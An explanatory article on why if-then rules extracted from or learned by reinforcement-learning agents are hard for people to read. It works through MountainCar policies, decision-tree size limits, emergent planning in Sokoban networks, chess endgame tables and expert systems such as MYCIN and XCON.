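# Why the rules learned by reinforcement-learning agents are hard to read, and what has been done about it

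## What is a learned rule, and what does it mean to read one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which action to take in which situation. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, rather than the correct answer, and over many attempts it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go and video games and to control robots. People can write out what such an agent has learned as if-then rules, but even a complete and correct list can leave its reader with little idea of what the agent does.

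*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the field's current vocabulary. A state is the situation the agent observes, and features are the numbers or facts that describe it. At each time step, the agent takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish. Some researchers give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. A policy is the agent's complete mapping from states to actions. It may assign each state a single action or a probability for each action.

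### A weak car in a valley

MountainCar, a test problem from Andrew Moore's 1990 PhD thesis, is small enough to show all of this with real numbers. A car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. The documentation page for the standard version, the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, lists two features: position, from −1.2 to 0.6, and velocity, from −0.07 to 0.07, with positive values for movement to the right. The agent has three actions: push left (−1), no push (0) and push right (+1). The simulator then computes

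new velocity = velocity + 0.001 × push − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

new position = position + new velocity

At each step, the engine changes the car's velocity by 0.001 and gravity changes it by up to 0.0025. Gravity is stronger than the engine between positions of about −0.39 and +0.39, and the flag is beyond that stretch, at 0.5. The car starts at rest near the valley floor, so it has to rock back and forth until it is moving fast enough to cross the stretch.

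Each step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps. A return of −101 therefore means that the car arrived in about 101 steps, and a car that never arrives scores −200. The reward for a single step gives almost no guidance on which way to push. From position −0.5 and velocity +0.02, a push to the right gives a new velocity of about 0.0208 and a push to the left about 0.0188, but both earn −1, and any difference in reward appears only dozens of steps later.

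Agents deal with this delay by estimating Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts by its policy afterwards. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, corrects its estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The reward for taking action a in state s is r, and s′ is the state that follows. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards. Once the estimates are good, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from MountainCar in which the car is climbing the left slope and has almost stopped. Pushing right has the highest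 Q-value there, −29.4. If later rewards count in full, that means about 29 more steps to the flag.

Most current agents compute Q-values with a neural network instead of storing them in a list. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 paper on imitating such networks with trees, uses a MountainCar network with two hidden layers, of 24 and 48 units. The network takes in position and velocity, each unit passes on a transformed weighted sum of its inputs, and three Q-values come out. The network has 1,419 adjustable numbers, for a problem with two features. Training shifts these numbers until the outputs predict the return better. It never produces a condition such as "velocity below zero", and none of the numbers stands for one, so someone has to find any regularities in the policy afterwards. A large table is no easier to read. *Towards Interpretable-AI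 Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (Dhebar, Deb and colleagues, 2020) sets out to explain an agent that consists of 151,941 stored elements.

### Three ways to write a policy down

A learned rule is an if-then statement that links conditions on the state to an action. It is either learned directly in training or extracted from a trained agent. Rules can be written as decision trees, plain rule lists, formulas, graphs or short programs. Decision trees are the most common form among methods that train a readable imitation of an opaque agent; Saulières counts 17 of them in 34 works.

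A rule list is the closest to ordinary language. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, in *Sample-based Rule Extraction for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, wrote one for MountainCar by hand:

- If the velocity is zero and the position is at most −0.4887, push right.
- If the velocity is zero and the position is greater than −0.4887, push left.
- If the velocity is negative, push left.
- Otherwise, push right.

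The velocity is zero only at the start of an episode, so the first two lines determine the first action and the last two determine every later action. The list earns an average return of −106.

A decision tree arranges the conditions as nested yes-or-no tests, each ending in further tests or in a leaf that names an action. The same researchers trained a network on MountainCar, recorded which action it took in which state, and fitted a tree to the records:

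- Velocity at most −0.00002476?
  - Yes: position at most −0.8492?
    - Yes: velocity at most −0.01360? If yes, push left; if no, no push.
    - No: push left.
  - No: velocity at most 0.01315?
    - Yes: position at most −0.4148? If yes, push right; if no, push left.
    - No: push right.

Two comparisons are enough to choose the action for a car at position −0.5, whether its velocity is +0.02 or −0.02. At +0.02, the first test fails because 0.02 is above −0.00002476. The next test on that side also fails because 0.02 is above 0.01315, so the action is to push right. At −0.02, the first test succeeds and the position is not below −0.8492, so the action is to push left.

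A learned rule can also be a formula, with no branches. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) prints a linear policy for MountainCar that computes a score for each of the three actions and takes the action with the highest score. Each score is a weighted sum of position and velocity plus a constant, so the whole policy consists of nine numbers. To find one action by hand, a reader does six multiplications and six additions and compares the results. At position −0.5, the policy chooses "push right" when velocity is +0.02 and "push left" when it is −0.02, as the tree does.

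Researchers also combine the forms. In a variant of MountainCar, the agent chooses how hard to push, anywhere from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right). In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) reduced a neural policy for this variant to two rules that perform as well as the network. Each rule has a formula instead of a fixed action. With position x and velocity v rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one rule sets the push to 0.8x + 0.4 and the other to 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9. The conditions that choose between them are oblique splits, which test a weighted sum of several features instead of a single feature.

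### Computing an action and grasping the policy

Anyone who can do arithmetic can now work out the linear policy's action in any state, without yet understanding how it behaves overall. In both worked states, the car pushes in the direction it is already moving, and this roughly describes most of the policy. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, state the same idea as a rule: accelerate right if the velocity is positive, left if it is negative, and either way if it is zero. Before asking twenty students to advise a learning agent, they explained the solution in everyday terms, as driving as high as possible on one side, then turning and accelerating the other way.

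Bignold and colleagues call this rule optimal, which is slightly generous. Engelhardt and colleagues' hand-written version of it averages −106, while their network averages −101. The gap of five steps is small, but it is a reminder that the short reading is an approximation, and the word "roughly" in it covers something definite. Subtract the linear policy's score for "left" from its score for "right". The result is again a weighted sum, Ax + Bv + C, and "right" beats "left" whenever it is positive. The two worked states show that B is positive, because a higher velocity at the same position turns the answer from left to right. The changeover between the two therefore comes at

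v = −(Ax + C) / B

This switching velocity is not fixed at zero. It shifts with position, along a straight line.

The tree contains a coarser version of the same thing. At positions up to −0.4148 its switching velocity is practically zero, and further right it jumps to 0.01315. A car at position −0.3 that is moving right at 0.01 therefore gets a push to the left, against its own motion. It does better to turn at once and start the next run-up, because even at full power to the right it would come to a stop after about a dozen steps, near position −0.24, far short of the flag. A reader can find the action at this leaf in three comparisons, but the tree doesn't include the reason for it, which depends on the physics of the valley and what happens over the following steps.

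Readers have to do similar work to understand ORCAID's two formulas. Both features are between 0 and 1, so the first formula gives values from 0.4 to 1.2 and the second gives values from −1.4 to −0.3. This means one rule always pushes right and the other always pushes left, and the formulas only adjust the force. The policy is easy to remember once a reader has noticed this.

Dhebar and colleagues' policy resists the same treatment. They replaced their large agent with two conditions on rescaled position x and velocity v, the first of which is

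|0.96 − 0.63/x² + 0.28/v − 0.22xv| ≤ 0.36

If the first condition fails, the car pushes left. If it holds, a second condition of similar form decides between pushing right and not pushing. The policy reaches the flag in 99.8% of episodes and can be applied with a pocket calculator. Its designers describe it as relatively interpretable, and it is, compared with a table of 151,941 elements. But it is hard to say what 0.63 divided by the square of the position means for a car in a valley, and a reader who has computed fifty actions from the formula may be no closer to a simple rule like "push the way you are moving".

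The technical term for readability in this sense is simulatability. In its strictest form, described by Lipton (2016) in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, it requires that a person can contemplate the entire model at once. Lipton also gives a more practical version, which requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A tree can meet the second requirement but not the first, because the number of nodes may grow much faster than the length of the path from the root to a leaf. Lipton therefore allows for two kinds of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the work needed to compute a single output.

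A policy can be hard to understand as a whole even when each of its actions is easy to follow. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled a MountainCar network into a decision tree by training the tree to imitate it. The tree grew to as many as 340 leaves and earned a return of −102, compared with the network's −101. An evenly balanced tree of that size needs at most nine comparisons per decision, so any single action is easy to follow. Understanding the whole policy, however, requires reading all 340 leaves, even though the behaviour can be described in one short sentence. Ringer and Tokic conclude that a policy must be compact enough to read and simulate, "not only explicit in form".

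Lipton concludes more broadly that no type of model is readable by nature. A deep decision tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The smallest networks Kohler and colleagues tried have two hidden layers of two units each. For MountainCar, such a network has 21 numbers, while a tree with 340 leaves has 339 tests. A person might still find the tree easier to read, because a threshold on velocity means something by itself, which a weight inside a network usually doesn't. Lipton treats this as a separate property, decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. Dhebar and colleagues' formula is short, but its parts are hard to explain individually. Researchers mostly use counts of leaves or parameters as a proxy for readability, since these are easy to measure.

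Lipton wrote about models that make one-off predictions and deliberately excluded reinforcement learning. His definitions carry over well to a single decision, because a policy also turns an input into an output. They do not cover the car's push to the left at position −0.3, which makes sense only as part of a longer swing.

### Interpretable or explained

Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish interpretability from explainability, two terms that many papers use interchangeably. A model is interpretable if a person can understand it by looking at the model itself. Explainability involves an additional step, usually after training, in which an outside method or a stand-in model gives insight into a system people cannot read directly. Both depend on the audience, since an engineer, an end user and a legislator will not find the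 same things intelligible. Saulières finds no agreed way of classifying the field's methods and uses "explanation" in both cases, admitting that this is an "abuse of language".

The distinction matters because the same tree can be both an interpretable policy and an explanation of a network. Engelhardt and colleagues' tree can drive the car without any network, but it also explains the network whose actions it imitates. One of its leaves outputs "no push" when the car is far up the left slope and either moving left slowly or almost stopped. When the researchers replaced that leaf with "push left", the tree became much simpler and the return stayed practically the same, at −105. The leaf was unnecessary for driving the car, but it recorded what the network does in those states, and the simpler tree no longer contains that information.

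## Why are learned rules hard to read?

The "no push" leaf in the MountainCar tree added almost nothing to the return, and superfluous rules like it are one reason learned rule sets are hard to read. There are at least five others: tests that cannot follow a slanted boundary, features that mean little to a reader, rewards that arrive long after the action, the number of policies that do equally well, and, in some agents, planning inside the network. Several of these usually occur together, but better methods can remove only some of them, because the others are inherent in the task.

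### Slanted boundaries

An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time, so every boundary between two actions runs parallel to an axis. That is why the MountainCar tree's boundary has two horizontal segments where the linear policy has a slanted line.

A small example shows how many leaves a slanted line costs. Take two features, x and v, each between 0 and 1, and the policy "go right if x + v exceeds 1, otherwise go left". The boundary is a diagonal of the unit square. A tree can approximate it by cutting x into k strips of equal width and testing v once in each strip, at the height the diagonal has in the middle of the strip. That makes two leaves per strip and 2k in all. The result is a staircase, and the tree is wrong in the small triangles between the staircase and the diagonal. Each strip has two of them, with sides of 1/(2k) and an area of 1/(8k²), so the total error is

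2k × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k)

Reducing the error to 1% therefore takes 25 strips and 50 leaves, while a single oblique split on x + v makes no errors with two leaves.

No other arrangement of the leaves gives a smaller error. Each leaf is a rectangle, so if it covers a stretch of the diagonal of width a, it contains the whole a-by-a square around that stretch. Half of the square belongs to "left" and half to "right", but the leaf can assign only one action, so it is wrong on an area of at least a²/2. The widths of all the stretches add up to 1, and the total error is smallest when the widths are equal. With m leaves, the smallest error is m × (1/m)²/2, or 1/(2m), which for 50 leaves is 1% again.

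More features make this much worse. With a third feature w and the policy "go right if x + v + w exceeds 1.5", the 25 strips become 625 columns. The boundary passes through 493 of them, and each of these needs two leaves, so the tree has about 1,000 leaves for roughly the same error. With four features and a threshold of 2, the same construction takes about 22,000 leaves. With n features, the number of leaves grows roughly as k^(n−1), while the oblique split gains one weight per feature. These figures count every state equally. A real agent spends most of its time in a small part of the state space, and a tree can be coarse everywhere else, so extracted trees are usually far smaller.

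Trees also repeat themselves, even when all features are simple categories. Gaines, in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, works through a chess problem in which White has a king and rook and Black a king and knight. The question is whether Black's game is safe or lost. There are 647 cases, 613 of them safe. Converting a decision tree for the problem into plain rules gives fifteen rules, nine for "safe" and six for "lost". Gaines reduces them to one sentence. The game is safe unless the black king, the rook and the knight stand in line, the rook bears on both black pieces, and two further conditions hold:

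- the black king is at distance 3 from the knight, or the knight is at distance 1 from the white king;
- the black king is at distance 2 or 3 from the rook, or the rook is at distance 1 from the white king.

The upper condition can hold in two ways and the lower one in three, so a plain rule list has to include all six combinations. A tree can express "or" only by copying a branch. The nine rules for "safe" are unnecessary once "safe" is the default and "lost" is the exception. The fifteen rules and the sentence describe the same facts about chess.

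### Features and thresholds

An oblique split solves the problem of shape by adding up quantities whose sum may have no meaning, such as a position and a velocity. Individual features can also lack meaning. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish tabular data, in which every feature means something on its own, from raw data such as images, in which a single pixel is of no use by itself. A tree with five tests on pixels is short, but its reader learns only that five points on the screen matter. Glanois and colleagues point out that a simple model is still not decomposable if it is built on elaborate features that engineers have computed from simpler ones, because these inputs have no intuitive meaning.

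Rules are even harder to read when the agent has a memory. One network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban carries 6,144 memory values from step to step. A rule such as "if memory value 2,117 is above 0.42, go left" would be exact but useless until someone found out what that value represents. A rule can be hard to understand even when its variables have familiar names. For example, one agent trained on the video game Pong turned out to rely on its opponent's paddle.

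Thresholds have a similar problem. The first test in the MountainCar tree compares velocity with −0.00002476, which in practice checks whether the car is moving left. Tree-fitting programs usually put a threshold between two neighbouring values in the recorded data, so the exact digits depend on which states happened to be recorded. They have nothing to do with the physics of the valley, but a reader can't tell that from the tree.

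A concept can be short in one vocabulary and long in another, as an example from chess shows. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, looked at positions with a white king, a white rook and a black king, White to move. There are 64³, or 262,144, ways to place the three pieces, and about a third of them are illegal. A person can describe the illegal ones in three clauses: two pieces share a square, the kings stand next to each other, or the black king is in check. A program given only the names of the squares cannot refer directly to "next to", so the clause about the kings becomes a list of 420 pairs, beginning with "a1 and a2".

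Michie and Hayes-Michie gave such positions to CIGOL, a program that can invent new terms when they make its rules shorter. After two examples, with the kings on c4 and d5 and then on c5 and d6, it proposed a new relation that holds between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6. It labelled the relation "p39" and prompted the user for a better name. The user typed "adjacent", so the relation the program had found got its meaning from a person who already knew chess. When the researchers automated the user's part so that the program accepted every proposal, wrong generalisations usually got into the rules.

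### Reasons that lie in the future

Even a rule in plain words names an action without explaining why it is the right one. The justification is in rewards that may be dozens of steps away. Q-learning passes the value of each state back to the state before it, one step at a time. By the end of training, the agent has a number for every action but no record of the events that the number summarizes. In MountainCar, the value of −29.4 for pushing right indicates how far away the flag is, but not why pushing right leads there. A rule extracted from the agent usually omits even this number and keeps only the action with the highest value.

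The blog post *Can We Solve Chess One Day* (2010) describes an extreme example, a position that could have arisen from a game between Viswanathan Anand and Veselin Topalov. White can force checkmate in 99 moves, but the only winning first move is to move the king from f2 to g2. This move gives no check and does not advance the pawn that White needs to promote. The post calls it "a move neither of us understands". A computer has worked out every continuation, so the move is certainly correct, but its full justification has to cover every reply Black might make over the rest of the game.

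People who supervise an automated machine can have the same difficulty as readers of learned rules, because they see each action but not its purpose. *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, describes how the Dutch steel company Hoogovens automated a mill that rolls hot slabs into thin sheet in the 1970s. The controller used mathematical models instead of reinforcement learning, and the company kept its operators on as supervisors who could override it. The operators could not make sense of what the line was doing under computer control and were tempted to step in when it was running as intended. Later they learned to stand back, and then failed to step in when it was necessary.

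### Rules that cost the agent nothing

Training does not by itself favour short rules. Rudin and colleagues describe the usual recipe for an interpretable model as minimising

average loss + C × interpretability penalty

where the loss measures the model's errors, the penalty measures, for example, its size, and C sets the balance between them. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected return and has no second term. A rule that duplicates another rule leaves the return unchanged, so training has no reason to remove it.

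Learned rules can also cover states that never occur. In MountainCar, a car at position −1.19 moving right at 0.07 would have been at −1.26 one step earlier, which is beyond the left end of the track, so this state never occurs. The network still computes three Q-values for it. If a tree is fitted to the network's outputs, sampled evenly over all positions and velocities, some of its leaves will describe what the agent would do in states that cannot occur.

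Many of the details that do affect behaviour make no difference to the return. For example, suppose a robot on a four-by-four grid has to reach the top right corner and loses one point per step. It has to go right in the top row and up in the last column. In each of the other nine squares, the two moves are equally good, so 2⁹, or 512, different policies earn the best possible return from every square. One of them is "go right, and in the last column go up", which a tree can express with a single test. Most of the others mix the two moves without any pattern, so a tree needs many tests to reproduce them. Which policy the agent learns depends on accidents such as the starting values of its network and the order of its early experiences, and there is no further reason why the robot goes up in one square and right in the next.

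Rudin and colleagues discuss a closely related situation in ordinary prediction. They call the set of all models whose error is close to the minimum the Rashomon set, a term that goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman. According to theoretical work they cite, a large Rashomon set is more likely to contain some interpretable models. The grid is a small example, since one of the 512 policies is very easy to read. But the result applies when someone is free to choose between models. It doesn't help a reader who wants to know what one particular trained agent does, because the accidental details are part of what that agent does.

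### Planning inside the network

A policy maps the current state to an action, but the network that computes it may do much more than check conditions. Some agents, such as MuZero, have an explicit model of their environment and use it to search through possible futures before each move. Model-free agents have no such model, and until recently it was unclear whether they could still learn to plan or only behaved as if they did.

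Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in Sokoban, where the player moves around walls on an eight-by-eight board and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's network has three layers, each with 32 memory values for every square of the board, and it updates them three times before each move. The researchers trained it on 250 million moves, then searched its memory for the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, if it ever does, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square.

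They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict such information from a network's internal values. Each probe took as input only the 32 values for a single square and had 160 adjustable numbers, too few to solve the puzzle on its own. The probes predicted the agent's future moves far better than similar probes given the board instead of the memory. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps.

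The routes also improved with time. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it fifteen extra updates, the probes' predictions became steadily more accurate. In some levels the arrows first showed an obvious route that was blocked, and then a longer one. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

None of this shows that the agent uses the routes, so Bush and colleagues changed them. They built levels with a short and a long way to the goal; the agent normally takes the short one. Then they added values to its memory that marked the short way as "never" and the start of the long way with the right direction. The intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long way. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each kind, with random values of similar size for comparison.

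| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Random values | Route of a box | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The evidence is strong for the agent's own route but weaker for the boxes, particularly in the first layer, where nearly half of the attempts failed. The claim that the agent evaluates its plans is supported mainly by selected examples. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether model-free agents plan in general.

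*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) goes further and explains part of the mechanism of a Sokoban network. Certain memory values, called path channels, each stand for one direction. A high value at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The connections between these channels encode how each move changes a position, and they extend a route square by square. Obstacles put negative values into the channels. These values travel back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

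Neither group tried to extract rules from its agent, but it is easy to see why this would be difficult. Whether to push a box left may depend on a wall at the other end of the board. A rule that tests squares has to mention every square on the route, and each alternative route needs its own rule. An empty board of this size has 3,432 shortest routes between opposite corners. A search procedure checks routes as needed and fits into a few lines, whereas rules that test the current board have to list in advance what the search would find. Taufeeque and colleagues' account of the network is quite readable, but it describes a procedure, which no list of conditions and actions could replace at similar length.

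### Chess endgames and the human window

Chess endgames can help test whether the neural network is the main reason learned rules are hard to read, because computers have solved many of them completely without one. The program starts from all checkmates with a given set of pieces and works backwards until it has a result for every position. This produces a table of perfect play, free of approximation and accidents of training.

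In 1977, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought such a table to a conference in Toronto. It covered king and queen against king and rook, about four million positions. The side with the queen wins from almost all of them, and chess masters can normally do so against any human opponent. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried to beat the table's defence and failed repeatedly. They then asked what the key ideas behind it were, and nobody could answer. Van Emden and Vellino quote Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher in Edinburgh, who explained: "The program has no conceptual interface."

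A program can play a chess endgame in two extreme ways. It can look up the position in a table, or it can contain only the rules of chess and search through all continuations. Michie calls the table executable but not intelligible for humans, because anyone can look up a move in it but the moves come without reasons. He calls the search program intelligible but not executable, because anyone can check that it is correct but no one can carry out the search in their head. His term for the range in between, where a program is both, is the human window. He thought researchers should find out whether such a range exists for each task and, if so, write the program to fit into it.

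Perfect play in chess has a short description. Van Emden and Vellino estimate that the code for searching the whole game would take about 10,000 bytes, whereas a table of every legal position would be far too large for any computer. The difficulty is finding a short description that a person can also apply within a few minutes.

Experts have tried to find one by studying the tables. John Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied king and two bishops against king and knight, with Thompson's table to consult. When the researchers tested him, he had mastered only part of the endgame. For a harder endgame, queen against two bishops, they sent thirteen grandmasters a perfectly played win of 71 moves and asked them to divide it into phases. Three replied, and all three asked that their comments remain private. The researchers attributed this to awe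 at the complexity of the problem. They may be right, but some of the grandmasters may have been too busy to reply. Roycroft's test is stronger evidence, since he had put real effort into learning the endgame.

Decision trees did not help at first. Ross Quinlan, the inventor of the tree-growing program ID3, applied it to another question about rook against knight: does the side with the knight lose the piece or get checkmated within three half-moves? Chess masters may need half a minute to answer and occasionally get it wrong. Quinlan drew up 49 attributes to describe a position, and the program took 34 seconds to grow a tree of 177 nodes from 715 examples. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, reports that the tree was accurate and ran five times faster than the best search program Quinlan could write. But the tree made no sense at all to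 a chess master who saw it; it was "just a total blackout". Michie's group had the same experience with other chess material. These are reports of experts' reactions, not controlled tests, but they are hard to explain by bad vocabulary alone, because Quinlan had chosen the attributes by hand.

Dividing the problem up did help. Shapiro, a member of the Edinburgh group, studied endgames in which a white pawn is one step from becoming a queen and Black has a rook. There are 209,718 legal positions, and the question is whether White wins. According to Gaines, chess experts split this question into nine smaller ones, such as whether there is a threat that delays the pawn. Each smaller question had at most seven attributes and its own small tree, and the nine trees had 122 nodes in total. Shapiro reports that people could understand the rules. Gaines then merged the nine trees into one that gives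 the same answers, and found the result incomprehensible. The merged tree lacked the names of the intermediate questions, which had conveyed much of the meaning.

This result is encouraging but has two limits. Each attribute could take up to a screenful of code to compute, so part of the complexity had moved from the tree into the attributes. The rules also determine only whether a position is won, not how to win it. Gaines later obtained a rule set of similar size without the division into nine questions, by allowing exceptions to rules. But the program still used the experts' attributes, and Gaines judged the rules' readability without testing them on chess players.

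### What better methods can change

People failed to find short, usable rules for the endgames even with perfect information, and a network cannot have caused that failure. This doesn't prove that such rules are impossible. Shapiro's pawn endgame, which also looked hopeless as a single tree, is a reason not to give up too early.

The shape of the tests is the easiest cause to remove. Oblique splits and default rules with exceptions shorten a rule set without changing the policy, though oblique splits require the reader to interpret weighted sums. Penalizing size, or pruning after training, removes duplicate rules and rules for impossible states. Accidental choices between equally good actions can also be removed if the goal is only a good policy to use. Someone trying to understand a particular agent needs the policy that agent learned, even if a shorter one has the same return.

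Better methods can only partly solve the vocabulary problem. A program can propose new groupings, as CIGOL did, but a person has to recognise them, and there may be no existing word for them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) still managed to extract new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, though they noted that such knowledge is often hard to extract and may be hard to learn from.

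Delayed rewards and the need for search are properties of the task. They make the rules only slightly harder to read in MountainCar, where the need to build up speed explains almost every rule. In Sokoban or a difficult endgame, an agent that did not plan would need an enormous stock of memorised cases to play equally well, and its rules would be no shorter. The remaining option is to accept less than perfect play. In *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, Sadikov and Bratko (2006) automatically divide an endgame into stages, each with its own objective, and leave the details within a stage to a search. They aim for strategies that reach each goal reliably, as a human expert would, but not necessarily in the fewest moves.

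## How do learned rule sets compare with hand-written ones?

People wrote if-then rules by hand long before they trained agents to produce them. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built expert systems, programs that give advice by applying rules supplied by human experts. These rules have the same form as learned ones, so if they are easier to understand, the reason must be something the experts contributed.

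### What the authors of MYCIN left out

MYCIN was a Stanford program with about 450 rules for diagnosing infections and choosing antibiotics. Its designers wanted a simple, uniform notation that would be easy to modify and would let the program explain its advice. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) discusses one rule in detail: if a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking corticosteroids and only circumstantial evidence is available, the cause may be E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella pneumoniae (0.2) or Pseudomonas aeruginosa (0.1). The numbers express the strength of the evidence, and 1.0 means certainty.

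A physician can read this rule immediately because every term in it is a medical concept, unlike the threshold of −0.00002476 in the MountainCar tree. When a user asked "why?" during a consultation, MYCIN also printed the rule it was trying to apply and the goal behind it. A user who kept asking could follow the chain of goals from a question about the patient's general health up to the goal of finding the cause of the meningitis.

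MYCIN did well in several formal evaluations, so Clancey built a program called GUIDON to teach its rules to medical students. MYCIN's explanations were of little use to them, because it could only repeat its rules and had no record of why they were correct. For example, one rule forbids tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule doesn't include that reason. MYCIN could apply the rule without it, since the reasoning is the same for every child, but a physician needs it in unusual cases, such as when deciding whether a dangerous infection justifies the damage.

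Some rules need no such explanation because they follow from definitions or everyday facts, such as the rule that a male patient is not pregnant, or because they identify an organism by its known properties. Clancey found that rules about causes were harder to justify because doing so requires an account of the disease.

The order of the conditions within a rule also carried unstated meaning. One rule checks that the patient is over 17 before checking for alcoholism, so the program does not ask about alcoholism in children. In the written rule, the age check looks like another piece of medical evidence. But the order of the rules meant nothing, because MYCIN tried them in numerical order. A student who watched the program ask its questions could not tell which parts of the sequence were deliberate.

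Even an expert's rule can be much longer than the idea behind it. MYCIN's rule about protein in the spinal fluid divides the possible values into five ranges and assigns weights to several types of meningitis in each, 18 weights in all. The expert summed it up for Clancey in one sentence that was not in the program: values below 40 suggest a viral infection, and values above 100 suggest a bacterial or fungal infection or tuberculosis.

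The authors could not always have written their reasons down. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. Some of the reasons they had learned were wrong. Medical students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid indicates bacteria by picturing the bacteria eating it, an explanation that research had already discredited. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) describes rule explanations as rationales composed after the fact, which help later readers interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct. Clancey had once labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but decided years later that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate.

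### The upkeep of XCON

People who had not written MYCIN's rules found them difficult to modify. This problem was far more serious in XCON, an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure its computers. XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that it grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it became increasingly hard to change, and DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, for its successor.

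People wrote XCON's rules in the vocabulary of DEC's own products, so unfamiliar features cannot explain the trouble. In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor attribute difficulties of this kind to rules whose function nobody has clearly specified. *A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development* names another cause, the control strategy, which determines which rule the program applies next. Programmers complained of rules that applied when they shouldn't, or in the wrong order. Even a clear rule can have an effect that depends on thousands of others.

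### Learning classifier systems

Some learning programs produce large rule sets of this kind without a person writing the rules. A learning classifier system maintains a population of if-then rules and improves it by trial and error. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (Heider, Stegherr and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers first designed these systems as reinforcement learners and later extended them to other kinds of learning. The best-known version, XCS, can learn from reward alone.

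Suppose XCS is learning MountainCar, and the car is at position −0.5 with velocity +0.02. In this invented example, three rules apply:

| Rule | Position | Velocity | Action | Predicted return | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.05 | push right | −60 | 0.6 |
| B | any | −0.01 to 0.07 | push right | −80 | 0.2 |
| C | −0.6 to −0.3 | any | push left | −74 | 0.5 |

Fitness measures how accurate a rule's predictions have been compared with those of the rules that applied alongside it. XCS then goes through five steps:

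1. Matching: XCS collects all rules whose conditions hold in the current state. If it finds none, it creates a new rule around that state.
2. Weighted voting: For each action, XCS averages the predictions of the matching rules, weighted by fitness. "Push right" gets (0.6 × −60 + 0.2 × −80) / 0.8 = −65, and "push left" gets −74. The car therefore pushes right, unless XCS is trying out a random action.
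3. Reward update: The step earns −1. If the best vote in the next state is −62, the new estimate for pushing right is −63, as in Q-learning without discounting. Rules A and B each move part of the way towards it. With a learning rate of 0.2, A goes from −60 to −60.6 and B from −80 to −76.6. B was further off, so it loses fitness relative to A. Rule C stays the same, because the car did not push left.
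4. Genetic search: From time to time, XCS copies two fit rules that recommended the chosen action, exchanges parts of their conditions and shifts some of the limits at random. When the population exceeds its maximum size, XCS deletes rules, preferably unfit ones.
5. Subsumption: If the conditions of a new rule lie entirely within those of its parent, and the parent is accurate and experienced, XCS discards the new rule and counts the parent as one more copy. A version of rule A restricted to positions from −0.7 to 0 could disappear in this way.

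Each of the three rules is easy to read, but none alone determines what the car does. If A and B exchanged their fitness values, the vote for "push right" would fall to −75 and the car would push left, even though every condition and action stayed the same. To predict an action, a reader has to find all the matching rules and average their predictions, whereas in a decision tree exactly one leaf applies.

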